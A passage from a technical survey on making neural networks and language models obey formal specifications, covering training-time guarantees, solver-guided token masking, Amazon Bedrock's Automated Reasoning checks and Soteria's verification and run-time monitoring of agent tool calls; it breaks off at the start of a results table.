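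Francobaldi and Lombardi compared SMLE with two alternatives. Correcting the training labels to satisfy the rules, with no other safeguard, produced networks that broke the hardest rules on more than half of the test inputs. Correcting each output at run time guaranteed compliance but was up to about 8,000 times slower than the plain network, on rules that forbid certain pairs of labels. SMLE was only about twice as slow as the plain network, and in most tests its accuracy was close to that of the alternatives. The 8,000-fold slowdown is not typical of run-time correction, since the MaxSAT solver for ROAD-R enforced similar rules in about a millisecond. SMLE's guarantee does not yet account for floating-point errors.

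### DeepSaDe: a solver that trains the last layer

Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023), in *DeepSaDe*, use a solver during training so that the finished network needs no verification. Gradient descent, the usual training method, sets all the layers except the last. The solver then looks for last-layer weights w such that

for every input x in the permitted range, if P(x) then Q(f_w(x)).

The solver handles this as a MaxSMT problem, which extends MaxSAT to numbers. The rule is compulsory, and the optional constraints are that the network's outputs be close to the right answers on a batch of training examples. To avoid reasoning about the earlier layers, the method passes intervals through them and requires the rule to hold for every value within the resulting bounds. Extra connections copy the inputs that appear in P directly to the last layer, so the solver can refer to them.

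Updating the earlier layers afterwards changes those bounds and can invalidate the guarantee. The method therefore saves candidate networks just after the solver sets the last layer, and returns the best one.

The table compares DeepSaDe with the most accurate alternative on each task. The alternative for the digit task was an ordinary network, and the others were trained with a penalty for breaking the rule.

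| Task | Rule | Alternative's compliance | Alternative's result | DeepSaDe's result | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household expenses | Spending stays within income | 93.5% | Error 30.5 | Error 38.4 | 451 times longer |
| Loans | Low income and no credit history means refusal | 100% | 80.2% | 80.0% | 10 times |
| Music genre | The Beatles are rock or pop | 99.97% | 82.5% | 80.1% | 65 times |
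| Four digits | Predicted digits add up to more than 10 | 88% | 23.9% | 6.6% | 71 times |
| Sushi preferences | The ranking is consistent | 100% | 4.1% | 11.1% | 59 times |

DeepSaDe's outputs met the specification in every case. The loss of accuracy was negligible on the loan task, but on the digit task DeepSaDe got all four digits right less than a third as often as the ordinary network. On the sushi task, DeepSaDe was more accurate than the alternative, which needed a penalty so strong that it interfered with learning.

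The music classifier obeyed its rule on 99.97% of test examples, but for 42% of them Goyal and colleagues found a nearby input that broke the rule. DeepSaDe rules out such counterexamples within the permitted input range. Goyal and colleagues suggest setting that range from the smallest and largest values in the training data, which would leave inputs outside it with no guarantee.

### Choosing between a proof and a run-time check

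If a proof covers the whole specification, the network can run without the delay of a run-time check, and no component has to replace its outputs. This matters most where a shield is slow or its replacements are poor. But if the network has to be retrained to make the proof possible, it can lose accuracy, because retraining can change any output, while a run-time check changes only those that break a rule.

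Verification also lets engineers find a fault before anyone relies on the system. They could learn that a network changes a climb advisory to a dangerous descent, and retrain it before any aircraft uses it. A run-time monitor could block that advisory, but the engineers might learn of the fault only when it occurred in flight, and a replacement advisory would have to be ready within seconds.

The main advantage of a run-time check is that it works with a network of any size, because it treats the network as a black box. By contrast, the largest network for which Teuber and colleagues obtained a guarantee that holds for unlimited time has 270 ReLUs, and they report that comparable methods had not gone beyond 30 neurons.

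A run-time check also needs less rework when the network is retrained. In Particle World, the shield took 2.7 seconds to build and worked for all five agents. The division into safe and unsafe regions is valid only for one set of weights, so every retrained agent needs another two hours of proofs. With a control envelope, engineers can keep the proof about the vehicle but have to repeat the query about the network. SMLE and DeepSaDe produce a new guarantee as part of training, but the network has to be trained again if a rule changes, while a run-time system may need only a new rule file.

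Using one specification for both the proof and the run-time check saves work, but any mistake in it affects both. If the Particle World agent moved by 0.06 times its output instead of the specified 0.055, the verifier and the shield would both approve steps 9% longer than they had calculated. Adding a shield to a verified network does not protect against this error, so engineers still have to measure how far the agent moves.

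## Language models: checking each token for a valid completion

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a character. Its output vector contains a score for every token in its vocabulary. The system turns these scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Large language models are too big for the verifiers described so far, so engineers who want a guarantee about the text have to check it at run time.

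Checking only the finished text can waste a lot of work, because one early token can make every possible completion invalid. The system has to reject such a token before adding it to the text, just as a vehicle has to avoid approaching a wall too fast to stop.

### When a token is admissible

Let x be the prompt, s the text so far and t a candidate for the next token. The token is admissible if some continuation u makes the complete text obey the specification:

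∃u Φ(x, s t u).

Checking each token for a valid completion applies the existence check to an unfinished output. The system masks every token that would leave the text with no valid completion, setting its probability to zero and scaling up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the text so far has a valid completion, the mask always leaves at least the next token of that completion. If the mask would remove every possible first token, no text obeys the rules, and the system can abstain before it writes anything.

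Suppose a model must write three digits that add up to 20. The first digit can't be 1, because the other two add up to at most 18, which would make the total at most 19. The mask therefore removes 0 and 1 and leaves 2 to 9. If the model picks 7, the other two digits must add up to 13, so the second has to be between 4 and 9. If it then picks 8, the third can only be 5. A check that only required three digits would have accepted 1 as the first digit, and the conflict would have appeared only when no third digit worked.

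### How NetNomos learns its rules

*Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2025) applies this idea to computer-network data, such as packet records and traffic measurements. Models that generate such data make obvious mistakes, such as giving UDP packets flags that belong to a different protocol, TCP. Few network rules exist in machine-readable form, so the paper's system, NetNomos, first learns rules from real data.

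A learned rule is a list of conditions joined by "or", and it fits the data if every record meets at least one of them. For example, "if there is congestion, traffic reached half the link's capacity at some point" means the same as "there is no congestion, or traffic reached half the capacity". If two of five records show no congestion and the other three show traffic above half the capacity, the two conditions together cover all five, and dropping either would leave some uncovered. NetNomos searches for such minimal lists because a rule with fewer alternatives is stricter.

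Hè and colleagues compiled 147 benchmark rules from protocol standards and earlier papers. NetNomos learned all but eight of them in 24 hours per dataset. It also learned thousands of rules that hold only by coincidence or have no useful meaning. On MAWI, a dataset of internet backbone traffic, it found 50,989 rules, and a language model discarded 44,859 of them as meaningless. In tests where this filter had access to technical documents, at least 98.1% of the rules it kept were meaningful, but it discarded more than a fifth of the meaningful rules.

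Even a meaningful rule may hold only for the network that produced the data. Under one benchmark rule, web traffic originates only inside the internal network. This is true of the company network in that dataset, but enforcing the rule on data for a public web server would forbid ordinary visits.

### A solver call for each value

A companion paper by Hè and Apostolaki (2025), *Just-in-Time Logic Enforcement*, illustrates the generation step. The model has to reconstruct the traffic in each of five milliseconds from a total of 100 units. The link can carry 60 units per millisecond, and the network has reported congestion. There are three rules:

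- Each value is between 0 and 60.
- The five values add up to 100.
- If there is congestion, at least one value is 30 or more.

Without a solver, the model in the paper's example outputs 20, 15, 25, 70 and 8. The fourth value exceeds the link's capacity, and the total is 138.

With a solver, the system pauses after the first three values and finds which fourth values still allow a valid ending. The last two must add up to 40, and one of them must be at least 30 because none of the first three is. The fourth value can therefore be between 30 and 40, or between 0 and 10 so that the fifth is at least 30. The model picks 39, so the last value has to be 1.

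The system could instead let the model finish and then repair the list, as MaxSAT does for road-scene labels. But a repair needs a way to measure which valid output is closest, and Hè and Apostolaki point out that numerical distance often has little to do with meaning in network data. For example, port 443 is numerically closer to 442 than to 80, but 80 and 443 are both standard web ports. With a mask, the model's own probabilities determine which of the remaining values to use.

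### From values to digits

The solver works with whole numbers, but the model writes tokens. An ordinary vocabulary may contain the digit 6 only inside longer tokens such as "062", in which case no mask on tokens would let the model write a plain 6. NetNomos therefore gives each field its own vocabulary. The model writes numbers one digit at a time, but a category such as "TCP" as a single token. Hè and Apostolaki trained GPT-2, a language model design from 2019, from scratch with single-character tokens. A ready-made model with a fixed vocabulary would need another way to match tokens to numbers.

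The system then converts the solver's answer into allowed characters. If the fourth value must be in 0–10 or 30–40, the model can start with any digit, because every single-digit number is allowed. After a 3 it can write any second digit or end the number. After a 4 it can write only 0 or end the number.

This mask can produce a number far from the one the model would otherwise have written. A model that would have written 70 can still write the 7, since 7 is an allowed value. The mask then forbids a second digit, so the result is 7 instead of 70. Writing every number with two digits would prevent this particular change, because no allowed value would start with 7.

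### Violations, speed and fidelity

Hè and Apostolaki tested the method on measurements from Meta's data centres, where the model had to reconstruct about 30,000 short traffic series.

| Method | Rule violations | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 18.18% | 1.24 hours |
| GPT-2, discarding invalid outputs and retrying | 0% | More than 2 days |
| GPT-2 with a solver and four hand-written rules | 7.27% | 5.11 hours |
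| GPT-2 with a solver and 716 learned rules | 0% | 5.02 hours |

The solver made generation about four times slower, at roughly 0.6 seconds per series. Increasing the number of rules from four to 716 did not change the running time, so most of the delay probably comes from calling the solver at all. Hè and Apostolaki acknowledge that the overhead makes large-scale deployment impractical for now.

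The method guarantees a violation rate of 0% when the test uses the same rules as the solver. Hè and colleagues gave NetNomos a harder test by counting violations of the benchmark rules, some of which it had failed to learn. It had no violations on three of four datasets. It had some on MAWI, probably because it had missed six of the 32 benchmark rules there.

Generated data is of little use if it obeys the rules but doesn't resemble real traffic, so Hè and colleagues compared the generated and real distributions using two standard distance measures. On average, NetNomos's distances were 1.94 times lower than those of other generators on one measure and 27.9 times lower on the other. They also used the same trained model to forecast traffic, changing only the rules. The solver improved GPT-2's results by 15% to 43%, depending on the metric. GPT-2 with the solver was comparable to a specialised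 forecasting network, but it was not the best method tested.

### Specification-guided generation

Previti, Vandikas and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, start from rules that an engineer has already written, and their method works with existing language models. It fills in a list of variables, such as the components of a product. Before each choice, the solver computes the variable's feasible domain, which is the set of values that appear in at least one valid solution:

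dom(v) = { a : some assignment satisfies the specification and has v = a }.

For example, if v and w are integers with v + w < 4, 0 < v < 5 and 0 < w < 3, the feasible domain of v is {1, 2}. A value of 3 satisfies 0 < v < 5, but w would then have to be below 1, which violates 0 < w.

The solver and the language model alternate:

1. The solver computes the feasible domain of the next variable, given the values chosen so far.
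2. If only one value remains, the system writes it without calling the model.
3. Otherwise, the system builds a small grammar that accepts exactly the feasible values.
4. The model chooses a value while an ordinary grammar-constrained decoder masks tokens that do not fit the grammar.
5. The system adds the chosen value to the specification and moves on.

The grammar deals with the mismatch between values and tokens, so the model needs no special vocabulary.

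Previti and colleagues illustrate this with a laptop. A dedicated graphics card requires an extended battery, an i7 or i9 processor requires at least 16 GB of memory, and 16 GB or more requires an extended battery. Of the 108 combinations of components, 45 satisfy these rules. The table shows what happens when a user asks for a gaming laptop.

| Component | Feasible domain | Choice |
|---|---|---|
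| Processor | i5, i7, i9 | i7 |
| Memory | 16 GB, 32 GB | 16 GB |
| Graphics | Integrated, dedicated | Dedicated |
| Disk | 256 GB, 512 GB, 1,024 GB | 1,024 GB |
| Battery | Extended | Extended, without calling the model |

A decoder that enforced only the format could have combined the i7 with 8 GB of memory, because each is valid in its own field.

### How much the solver adds

Previti and colleagues tested their tool, SureGen, on 89 problems with up to 3,189 variables each, in areas such as product configuration, scheduling and routing. They used gpt-oss-120b, a much larger language model than GPT-2. They compared SureGen with a method that lets the model propose a value, uses the solver to check whether a valid completion remains, and blocks the value if none does.

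SureGen was faster on most problems because it needed fewer calls to the model. In the median problem, the rules determined 51% of the variables, so the system filled them in directly. With a 20-minute limit, SureGen timed out on one problem and the alternative on three. The alternative also failed on four problems with real-valued variables, where it can block one bad value after another and still have infinitely many left.

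The solver took a median of 1.1% of SureGen's running time, but it made GPT-2 about four times slower in the traffic test. This is partly because each call to gpt-oss-120b takes much longer than a call to GPT-2, so the solver's share of the time is smaller. Previti and colleagues also selected problems for which they could compute feasible domains repeatedly within their experimental budget, which excluded those where the solver would have been slowest.

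### When the rules leave only values the user does not want

The rules guarantee a valid laptop, but not one that matches the user's request. Suppose the prompt requests a standard battery. If the model first picks an i7, the rules require at least 16 GB of memory and therefore an extended battery. The system then writes "extended", although other valid laptops have a standard battery.

A second version of SureGen can backtrack. Before each choice, it queries the language model on whether any feasible value suits the prompt. If the output is no, the system adds a rule that excludes those values and undoes earlier choices until a solution exists again. Here it excludes the extended battery, which requires an i5, 8 GB of memory and integrated graphics, and so leaves only the disk to choose.

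Previti and colleagues compared the two versions on 98 specification-prompt pairs. The language model that generated the outputs also judged them, and classified 92 of the first version's outputs and 13 of the second's as conflicting with the prompt. When gpt-5.5 judged the outputs instead, the counts were 90 and 14. Both versions had met a conflict during generation on all 98 pairs, so these figures do not show how often conflicts occur in ordinary use.

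The second version can also report that no solution suits the prompt. It did so correctly for 33 of 35 prompts that contradicted the specification, and returned a conflicting solution for the other two. This result is weaker than a solver's "unsatisfiable" because it depends on the model's judgements. If the model wrongly rejects a value, the system excludes it from every later attempt, even where different earlier choices would have made it suitable. Previti and colleagues accept this in return for fewer model calls and a guarantee that the search ends if each variable has finitely many values.

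### Grammars: is the intersection of two languages empty?

For some kinds of rules, such as context-free grammars, a program can always decide quickly whether a valid completion exists. A context-free grammar builds strings by replacing symbols according to fixed rules, and it can describe nested structures such as matching brackets. Programmers use these grammars to define most of the syntax of programming languages and data formats.

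Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, apply them to diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens in any order. An unfinished text can then have several gaps, as in this piece of C++ code, where □ marks a gap:

int □() { □2; }

One valid completion is "int main() { return 2; }".

The method checks whether a completion exists by comparing two languages, meaning sets of strings. The first contains every string that the grammar permits, and the second contains every string that has the fixed pieces in the right order, with anything in the gaps. A completion exists exactly when the intersection of the two languages is not empty.

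A finite automaton can recognise the second language. It reads a string one character at a time, and its current state records how many of the fixed pieces it has found. The method then works out, for each grammar symbol A and each pair of states p and q, whether A can produce a string that takes the automaton from p to q:

1. Mark every combination in which A directly produces a single character, or nothing, that takes the automaton from p to q.
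2. If the grammar can replace A with B followed by C, and the method has marked B from p to r and C from r to q, mark A from p to q.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing new appears.

The intersection is non-empty exactly when the grammar's start symbol can generate a string that takes the automaton from its start state to an accepting state. A grammar with 100 symbols and an automaton with 50 states give 100 × 50² = 250,000 combinations of a symbol and two states to mark. This number grows polynomially with the sizes of the grammar and automaton, so the check takes polynomial time. If the method records which rules it used, it can also produce a valid completion.

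### Valid syntax and working code

Mündler and colleagues tested four diffusion models on C++ tasks. They stopped a run if it used up its 256 tokens or the check rejected 100 proposals. In the last version, the method then filled the remaining gaps with a completion from the intersection. Each cell gives the share of programs with valid syntax, followed by the share that passed all tests.

| Model | No check | Check on each token | Check, then automatic completion |
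|---|---|---|---|
| Dream 7B | 40.5% / 6.6% | 58.7% / 8.8% | 99.4% / 9.5% |
| DreamCoder 7B | 11.0% / 3.7% | 19.0% / 4.9% | 99.2% / 5.2% |
| LLaDA 8B | 13.3% / 3.8% | 36.1% / 5.0% | 99.7% / 5.3% |
| DiffuCoder 7B | 39.2% / 12.5% | 54.7% / 13.7% | 99.7% / 14.8% |

The middle column is well below 100% because the models often failed to reach a valid completion before the run stopped, even though one existed for every accepted token. Automatic completion fixed the syntax, but few of the additional programs passed the tests, since no model had generated the code that was filled in. Across all the diffusion tasks, the median increase in running time was 30%.

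The check also allows any number of tokens in a gap, so if three brackets are still open and only one position is left, it may report that a completion exists although none fits. The guarantee covers a length limit only if the specification includes it.

Grammars can handle simple arithmetic on small numbers. For the three digits, an automaton only has to track the position and the sum still needed. But it needs a separate state for every combination of facts that the rules depend on. Ten independent totals, each between 0 and 100, have more than 10²⁰ combinations, whereas an SMT solver can represent the totals with ten equations.

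### When deciding whether a completion exists is NP-hard

The main objection to solver-guided decoding is that the solver may take exponential time. Suppose the prompt contains a SAT formula and the model must write a satisfying assignment as a string of T's and F's. An initial T is admissible exactly when the formula has a solution in which the first variable is true, so computing the first mask requires solving a SAT problem.

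*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) concludes more generally that a fast token-by-token sampler cannot always match the filtered distribution, which is what remains after discarding every invalid text and scaling up the probabilities of the others by the same factor. The SAT example shows why, as long as the original model gives every string a nonzero probability. A sampler that matched the filtered distribution would write a satisfying assignment whenever one exists. A program could run it on any formula and check the result, and a failed check would mean that the formula is unsatisfiable. If each step took polynomial time, this would solve SAT in polynomial time, which nobody knows how to do.

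Previti and colleagues reply that specifications of practical interest are not necessarily hard. They add that when even the solver cannot compute the feasible values, methods that explore bad choices by making more language model calls are unlikely to do better. Their experiments support the first point for the problems they selected, but cannot establish a maximum solving time for a new specification.

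The system can also keep the guarantee when a query is slow. When the solver confirms that a token is admissible, it can also return a full valid completion, which the system stores. If the next query times out, the system can write the next token of that completion, which is certain to be admissible. The resulting text may suit the prompt less well, as in the C++ tests.

### How masking changes the probabilities

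Even when masking guarantees a valid text, it can produce valid texts in the wrong proportions. Suppose a model gives every digit the same probability and must again write three digits that add up to 20. The filtered distribution gives each of the 36 valid strings a probability of 1/36. Masking instead gives each of the eight allowed first digits a probability of 1/8, although some have many more valid endings than others.

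| First digit | Valid endings | Filtered distribution | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 11.1% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 8 | 22.2% | 12.5% |

The only valid string that starts with 2 is 299, so masking produces it 4.5 times too often.

To sample valid texts in the same relative proportions as the model, the system would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing from that token without the mask, produces a valid text. The mask replaces that chance with 1 whenever it is above zero. Computing the chance is usually much harder than checking whether it is zero, because it depends on the probabilities of all possible endings.

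The system can correct the proportions afterwards by recording how much probability the mask left at each step. For 299, this is 0.8 for the first digit and 0.1 for each of the others, and the product is 0.008. For any valid string that starts with 9, the product is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.064, which is eight times as large. The system can therefore make all 36 valid strings equally common by keeping every string that starts with 9, one in eight copies of 299, and corresponding shares of the rest. This discards about 44% of its outputs. Without the mask, it would have to discard 96.4%, because only 36 of the 1,000 three-digit strings are valid. Sampling methods published in 2025 try to restore the filtered distribution in real language models, but they need extra computation.

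The distortion matters most for synthetic data, where users also need the proportions to be right. In principle, discarding invalid outputs and retrying produces exactly the model's distribution restricted to valid outputs. Hè and Apostolaki nevertheless found that retrying gave less accurate results than masking, and they argue that retrying distorts the model's distribution. A more likely explanation is that GPT-2's own distribution matched real traffic poorly, and masking moved it closer.

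SureGen always takes the model's most likely admissible token, so it has no sampling proportions to preserve. A likely first choice can still leave only valid completions that suit the prompt badly, as with the i7 and the battery, which is why the second version can backtrack.

### Rules about what a text means

All these solvers and grammars work on things the text states explicitly, such as a number, a component or a bracket. They cannot decide whether a paragraph is polite or gives a customer misleading advice. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) presents Logitext, which handles such rules in two steps. The solver Z3 assigns true or false to each condition so that the logical rules hold, and a language model then tries to write text that fits these values. The solver guarantees that the values are consistent, but a language model has to judge whether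 the text matches them, as it does when a system checks finished text against a written policy.

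## Written policies: checking a chatbot's answers and an agent's tool calls

Companies usually write their rules on leave or refunds in prose, and chatbots answer questions about them in prose. Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Amazon Bedrock, uses language models to translate both the rules and the answers into logic so that an SMT solver can compare them. Bedrock gives customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, access to language models. The feature became generally available in August 2025. It checks the finished answer rather than constraining the text while a model writes it.

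### From a document to rules

Suppose a company has this policy: "Staff with at least 12 months' service can take study leave if their manager approves. Staff with less than 12 months' service cannot take study leave. Contractors cannot take study leave."

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how the system handles such a document. (Nearly all of them work at AWS.) A language model goes through it passage by passage and turns each statement into variables and rules. Here it might produce a number, "months", and three true/false variables, "approved", "contractor" and "leave", with these rules:

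- Rule 1: if months ≥ 12 and approved, then leave.
- Rule 2: if months < 12, then not leave.
- Rule 3: if contractor, then not leave.

Different passages may produce two variables for the same thing, so the system merges variables with similar descriptions. The system turned one real 274-page document into 1,467 rules over 1,968 variables.

An employee writes, "I've worked here for 18 months and my manager has approved. Can I take study leave?" and the chatbot answers "Yes". A language model translates the exchange into the premises "months = 18 and approved" and the claim "leave".

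### Four findings from two satisfiability tests

In one test, the solver checks whether the rules, the premises and the claim can all be true together. The other test replaces the claim with its negation. The table shows the results for four employees who all receive the answer "Yes".

| Premises | Can the claim be true? | Can the claim be false? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months, manager approved | Yes | No | Valid |
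| 8 months | No | Yes | Invalid |
| 18 months | Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |
| Contractor, 18 months, manager approved | No | No | Impossible |

In the first row, rule 1 forces "leave" to be true, so adding "not leave" produces a contradiction and the claim is proved. In the second row, rule 2 contradicts the claim. In the third row, the answer depends on whether the manager approves. In the fourth row, rule 1 requires leave and rule 3 forbids it, so the rules and premises contradict each other even without a claim. This case needs its own finding because any claim follows from a contradiction, so the system could otherwise prove both "Yes" and "No".

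For a network's output, "satisfiable" meant that the system had an acceptable output to use. Here it means that the answer is still unproved.

The fourth row also exposes a mistake in the translation. The ban on contractors is presumably an exception to the first sentence of the policy, so rule 1 should say "if months ≥ 12 and approved and not contractor". The mistake also affects the first employee, who never said whether he was a contractor. Under the faulty rules, no contractor can have both 12 months' service and a manager's approval, so the solver concludes that he isn't one and the finding is "valid". With the corrected rule, the finding is "satisfiable". A bad rule can therefore cause a wrong approval without producing a visible contradiction.

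### Where a solver helps, and what its language leaves out

An and colleagues give an example with arithmetic that is easy to get wrong. A senior citizen has $35.40 and wants to visit a park in the low season, when admission costs $37.50. The 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax bring the price to $35.75, so a chatbot answers that the money is not enough. But visitors can also buy credits for 60 cents each and spend them as dollars, though the discount then falls to 25%. With 15 credits, the total is just under $35.34. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both judged the chatbot's answer correct, while the solver found the cheaper option.

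The system nevertheless classified the answer as "satisfiable", because the visitor cannot enter without credits but can enter with them. "Invalid" would have been a better result, since someone who asks "Can I visit?" wants to know whether any way of paying works. To express a "no" in that sense, the claim would have to say that entry is impossible for every number of credits, but the system's logic has no quantifiers such as "for every". An and colleagues justify this omission by the simple structure of most policies.

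### What an application can do with each finding

Automated Reasoning checks reports its findings but does not block anything. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* calls this "detect mode", and it leaves the application to decide whether to send, rewrite or withhold an answer:

- **Valid:** send it. The finding lists the rules that support the claim.
- **Invalid:** ask the model to rewrite it, using the contradicting rules as feedback.
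- **Satisfiable:** ask the user for the missing fact, or add the condition ("Yes, if your manager approves"). The finding includes one scenario where the claim is true and one where it is false.
- **Impossible:** check the premises, then the rules.

Three other findings mean the system could not reach a logical result because the translation was ambiguous, nothing in the text matched the policy's variables, or the query was too complex.

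To test the feedback, An and colleagues had a language model revise answers about the policies of six businesses. After three rounds, the share of valid answers rose from 9% to 46%. Within five rounds, revision made valid 83% of the invalid answers and 69% of the satisfiable ones, but only a quarter of the ambiguous ones and none of the impossible ones. The system judged the revisions itself, so these figures are not independent evidence that the answers became correct.

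A correct "valid" result covers only what the variables capture. AWS gives the example of a student who claims a late homework deadline because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the system may find the claim valid. The system also accepts the user's premises without checking them, just as a run-time check accepts a sensor reading, so an employee who exaggerates his length of service gets an answer validated against the false figure.

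### How the system detects an ambiguous translation

The solver cannot check whether a formula means the same as the sentence it was translated from, so the system has three language models translate each exchange separately and uses the solver to compare the translations.

Suppose the chatbot writes, "You can take study leave once you have a year's service." The first model translates the condition as "months ≥ 12", the second as "not (months < 12)" and the third as "months > 12". The first two are equivalent, but the third excludes someone with exactly 12 months. A claim's confidence score is the share of translations that imply it without contradicting its premises. The version with "months ≥ 12" scores 2/3, while the version with "months > 12" scores 3/3 because it is weaker and the other two translations also imply it. By default, the system requires a score of 3/3 and reports anything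 lower as ambiguous.

All three models can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that the translation is right. They also use the same variables and rules, so comparing their translations cannot reveal an error in the policy model, such as the missing exception for contractors.

### What the figure of 99% measures

AWS's launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), does not define its headline figure or name a test set. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes the figure as up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses". The closest number in the paper by An and colleagues is 99.4%, but it measures what they call soundness, the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals.

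The system checked 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, making 1,689 decisions. It approved the answer in 169 of the 1,131 decisions where the answer was correct, and in 10 of the 558 where it was not.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1 − 10/1,689 | 99.4% |
| Precision (share of approvals that were right) | 169/179 | 94.4% |
| Recall (share of correct answers approved) | 169/1,131 | 14.9% |
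| Accuracy in the usual sense | (169 + 548)/1,689 | 42% |

A system that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall. They chose soundness because their customers want to know how often a request will end in a wrong approval. Precision is more useful to someone reading an approved answer, and by that measure about one approval in 18 was wrong.

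The solver-based system approved 10 wrong answers, while a panel of three language-model judges, which had to agree unanimously, approved 30. Most of this difference comes from the solver-based system approving fewer answers overall. The panel also approved 366 correct answers, so 7.6% of its approvals were wrong, compared with 5.6% for the solver-based system. Requiring three translations to agree similarly reduces both correct and wrong approvals. With a single translation, the system approved 317 correct answers and 27 wrong ones.

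The low recall matters less if the application can revise a rejected answer or pass it to a person, as An and colleagues intend. But each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, so low recall makes the checks slow and expensive relative to the number of answers they approve. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) proposes training smaller models for the translation and reports an inference cost 5 to 20 times lower.

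### Improving the rules

In the test above, nobody had reviewed the rules that the language model extracted. An and colleagues studied the effect of a review on Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first denies refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions much later, including one for passengers who were denied boarding. The first translation, like rule 1 in the leave example, missed the connection between the rule and its exceptions. A question about denied boarding produced the finding "impossible" together with the two conflicting rules, so the reviewers could see what to repair.

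After several person-hours of review, the system approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 wrong answers, down from two. The second result is encouraging but weak, because a system that approves 10% of wrong answers would still approve none of 18 about 15% of the time. In addition, only about a third of the test cases were withheld from the reviewers.

AWS has since automated parts of this work. *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced a tool that writes test questions and answers from the policy. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) introduced one workflow that keeps revising the policy until it passes the customer's tests, and another that rewrites variable descriptions so that translations agree more often.

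Both workflows depend on people knowing what the policy should mean. The first would repair rule 1 if a test involved a contractor, but would leave the fault in place if no test did. The second can clarify whether "months" counts only completed months, but it cannot decide what an unclear policy is supposed to mean. For instance, Ryanair's policy offers a possible refund for delays of at least five hours without making clear whether passengers who flew anyway qualify. If a rewritten description makes three models agree on one reading, the system will stop reporting an ambiguity that the company still has to settle.

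### Evidence from outside Amazon

No outside test of the product is known, and the researchers' version of the test data is not public, so others cannot repeat the measurement exactly. An and colleagues made the wrong answers in the data by removing or changing conditions in correct answers, and they note that real chatbots may make other kinds of mistake.

In ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations*, published when the feature was in preview, Peter van der Putten, an outside expert at the software company Pegasystems, expected it to help in narrow domains with known rules, but not against every kind of false statement. His view fits the later results, though it is not a test of them.

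Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett check the translation itself in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. They translate a sentence into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a formal tool to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. If the formulas differ, there is an error, and the difference helps to locate it. Equivalence is weaker evidence that the translation is correct, because the later steps can preserve a mistake made in the first. For example, if the first step turns "at least 12 months" into "months > 12", the English version will be "more than 12 months", and the second formula will match the first.

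### Why a tool call is easier to check

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a function that cancels an airline booking. A call to this function has a name and labelled values, such as a reservation number of "RES123" and a reason of "other". A program can read these without a language model, so only the policy needs translating into logic. Engineers can translate it once and review the result, whereas a system that checks free text must also translate every new answer while the customer waits.

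Translating the policy into formal rules remains hard. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) independently generates two formal versions of a manual and uses an SMT solver to find a sequence of tool calls on which they differ. Each such sequence points to an error in one of the two versions.

Tool calls also don't show whether the agent followed some rules, such as a duty to be polite. And a structured value in a call can be false. For example, if the agent enters "health" as the reason for a cancellation, a program can check that the policy allows this reason, but not that the customer gave it.

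### How Soteria verifies a plan

Soteria, which He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, present, checks an agent's calls twice: as part of a plan before the agent acts, and one by one while it acts. Its specification has two parts. Each tool has a contract, with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its result. A payment tool, for example, may require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. Policy rules cover the whole sequence of calls. One airline rule is

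for every cancellation c, there is an earlier check c′ on the same reservation which confirmed that no flight has been flown.

A language model drafts the contracts and rules, and people correct them. For each task, the system then works as follows:

1. A language model writes a plan in a small programming language, using verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds.
2. Dafny, a program verifier that relies on the solver Z3, tries to prove that every call meets its precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every path through it obeys the policy rules.
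3. If a proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times.
4. The agent carries out the task with the plan as a guide, while a monitor checks each call and blocks any that would break a rule.

Suppose the first plan looks up a reservation, calculates how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if that was within 24 hours. It never checks whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. To verify the plan, Dafny keeps a symbolic list of the calls on each path. The list for the path that cancels has no flight check before the cancellation, so the proof fails before the agent changes the booking.

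The monitor is necessary because the agent may depart from a verified plan, and because Soteria continues with a partly verified plan if the retries run out. The monitor adds the proposed call to the record of past calls and evaluates the rules on the result. Every value in the record is known, so the monitor needs no solver and the check takes negligible time.

The monitor alone could leave an agent with no way to proceed, because blocking a bad call does not show what to do instead. It also cannot enforce a duty to act later. For example, one rule in the tests requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. No single call breaks this rule, so the monitor has nothing to block and can only detect the omission at the end. A verified plan includes the required step from the start and shows how to reach an acceptable ending, even if that ending is a refusal.

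### What Soteria achieved

The tests covered 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 Toolathlon tasks involving files and documents. A task counts as a success if the agent completes it without breaking a rule. The table compares Soteria with the best alternative in each case, which was either another run-time guardrail or no guardrail.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
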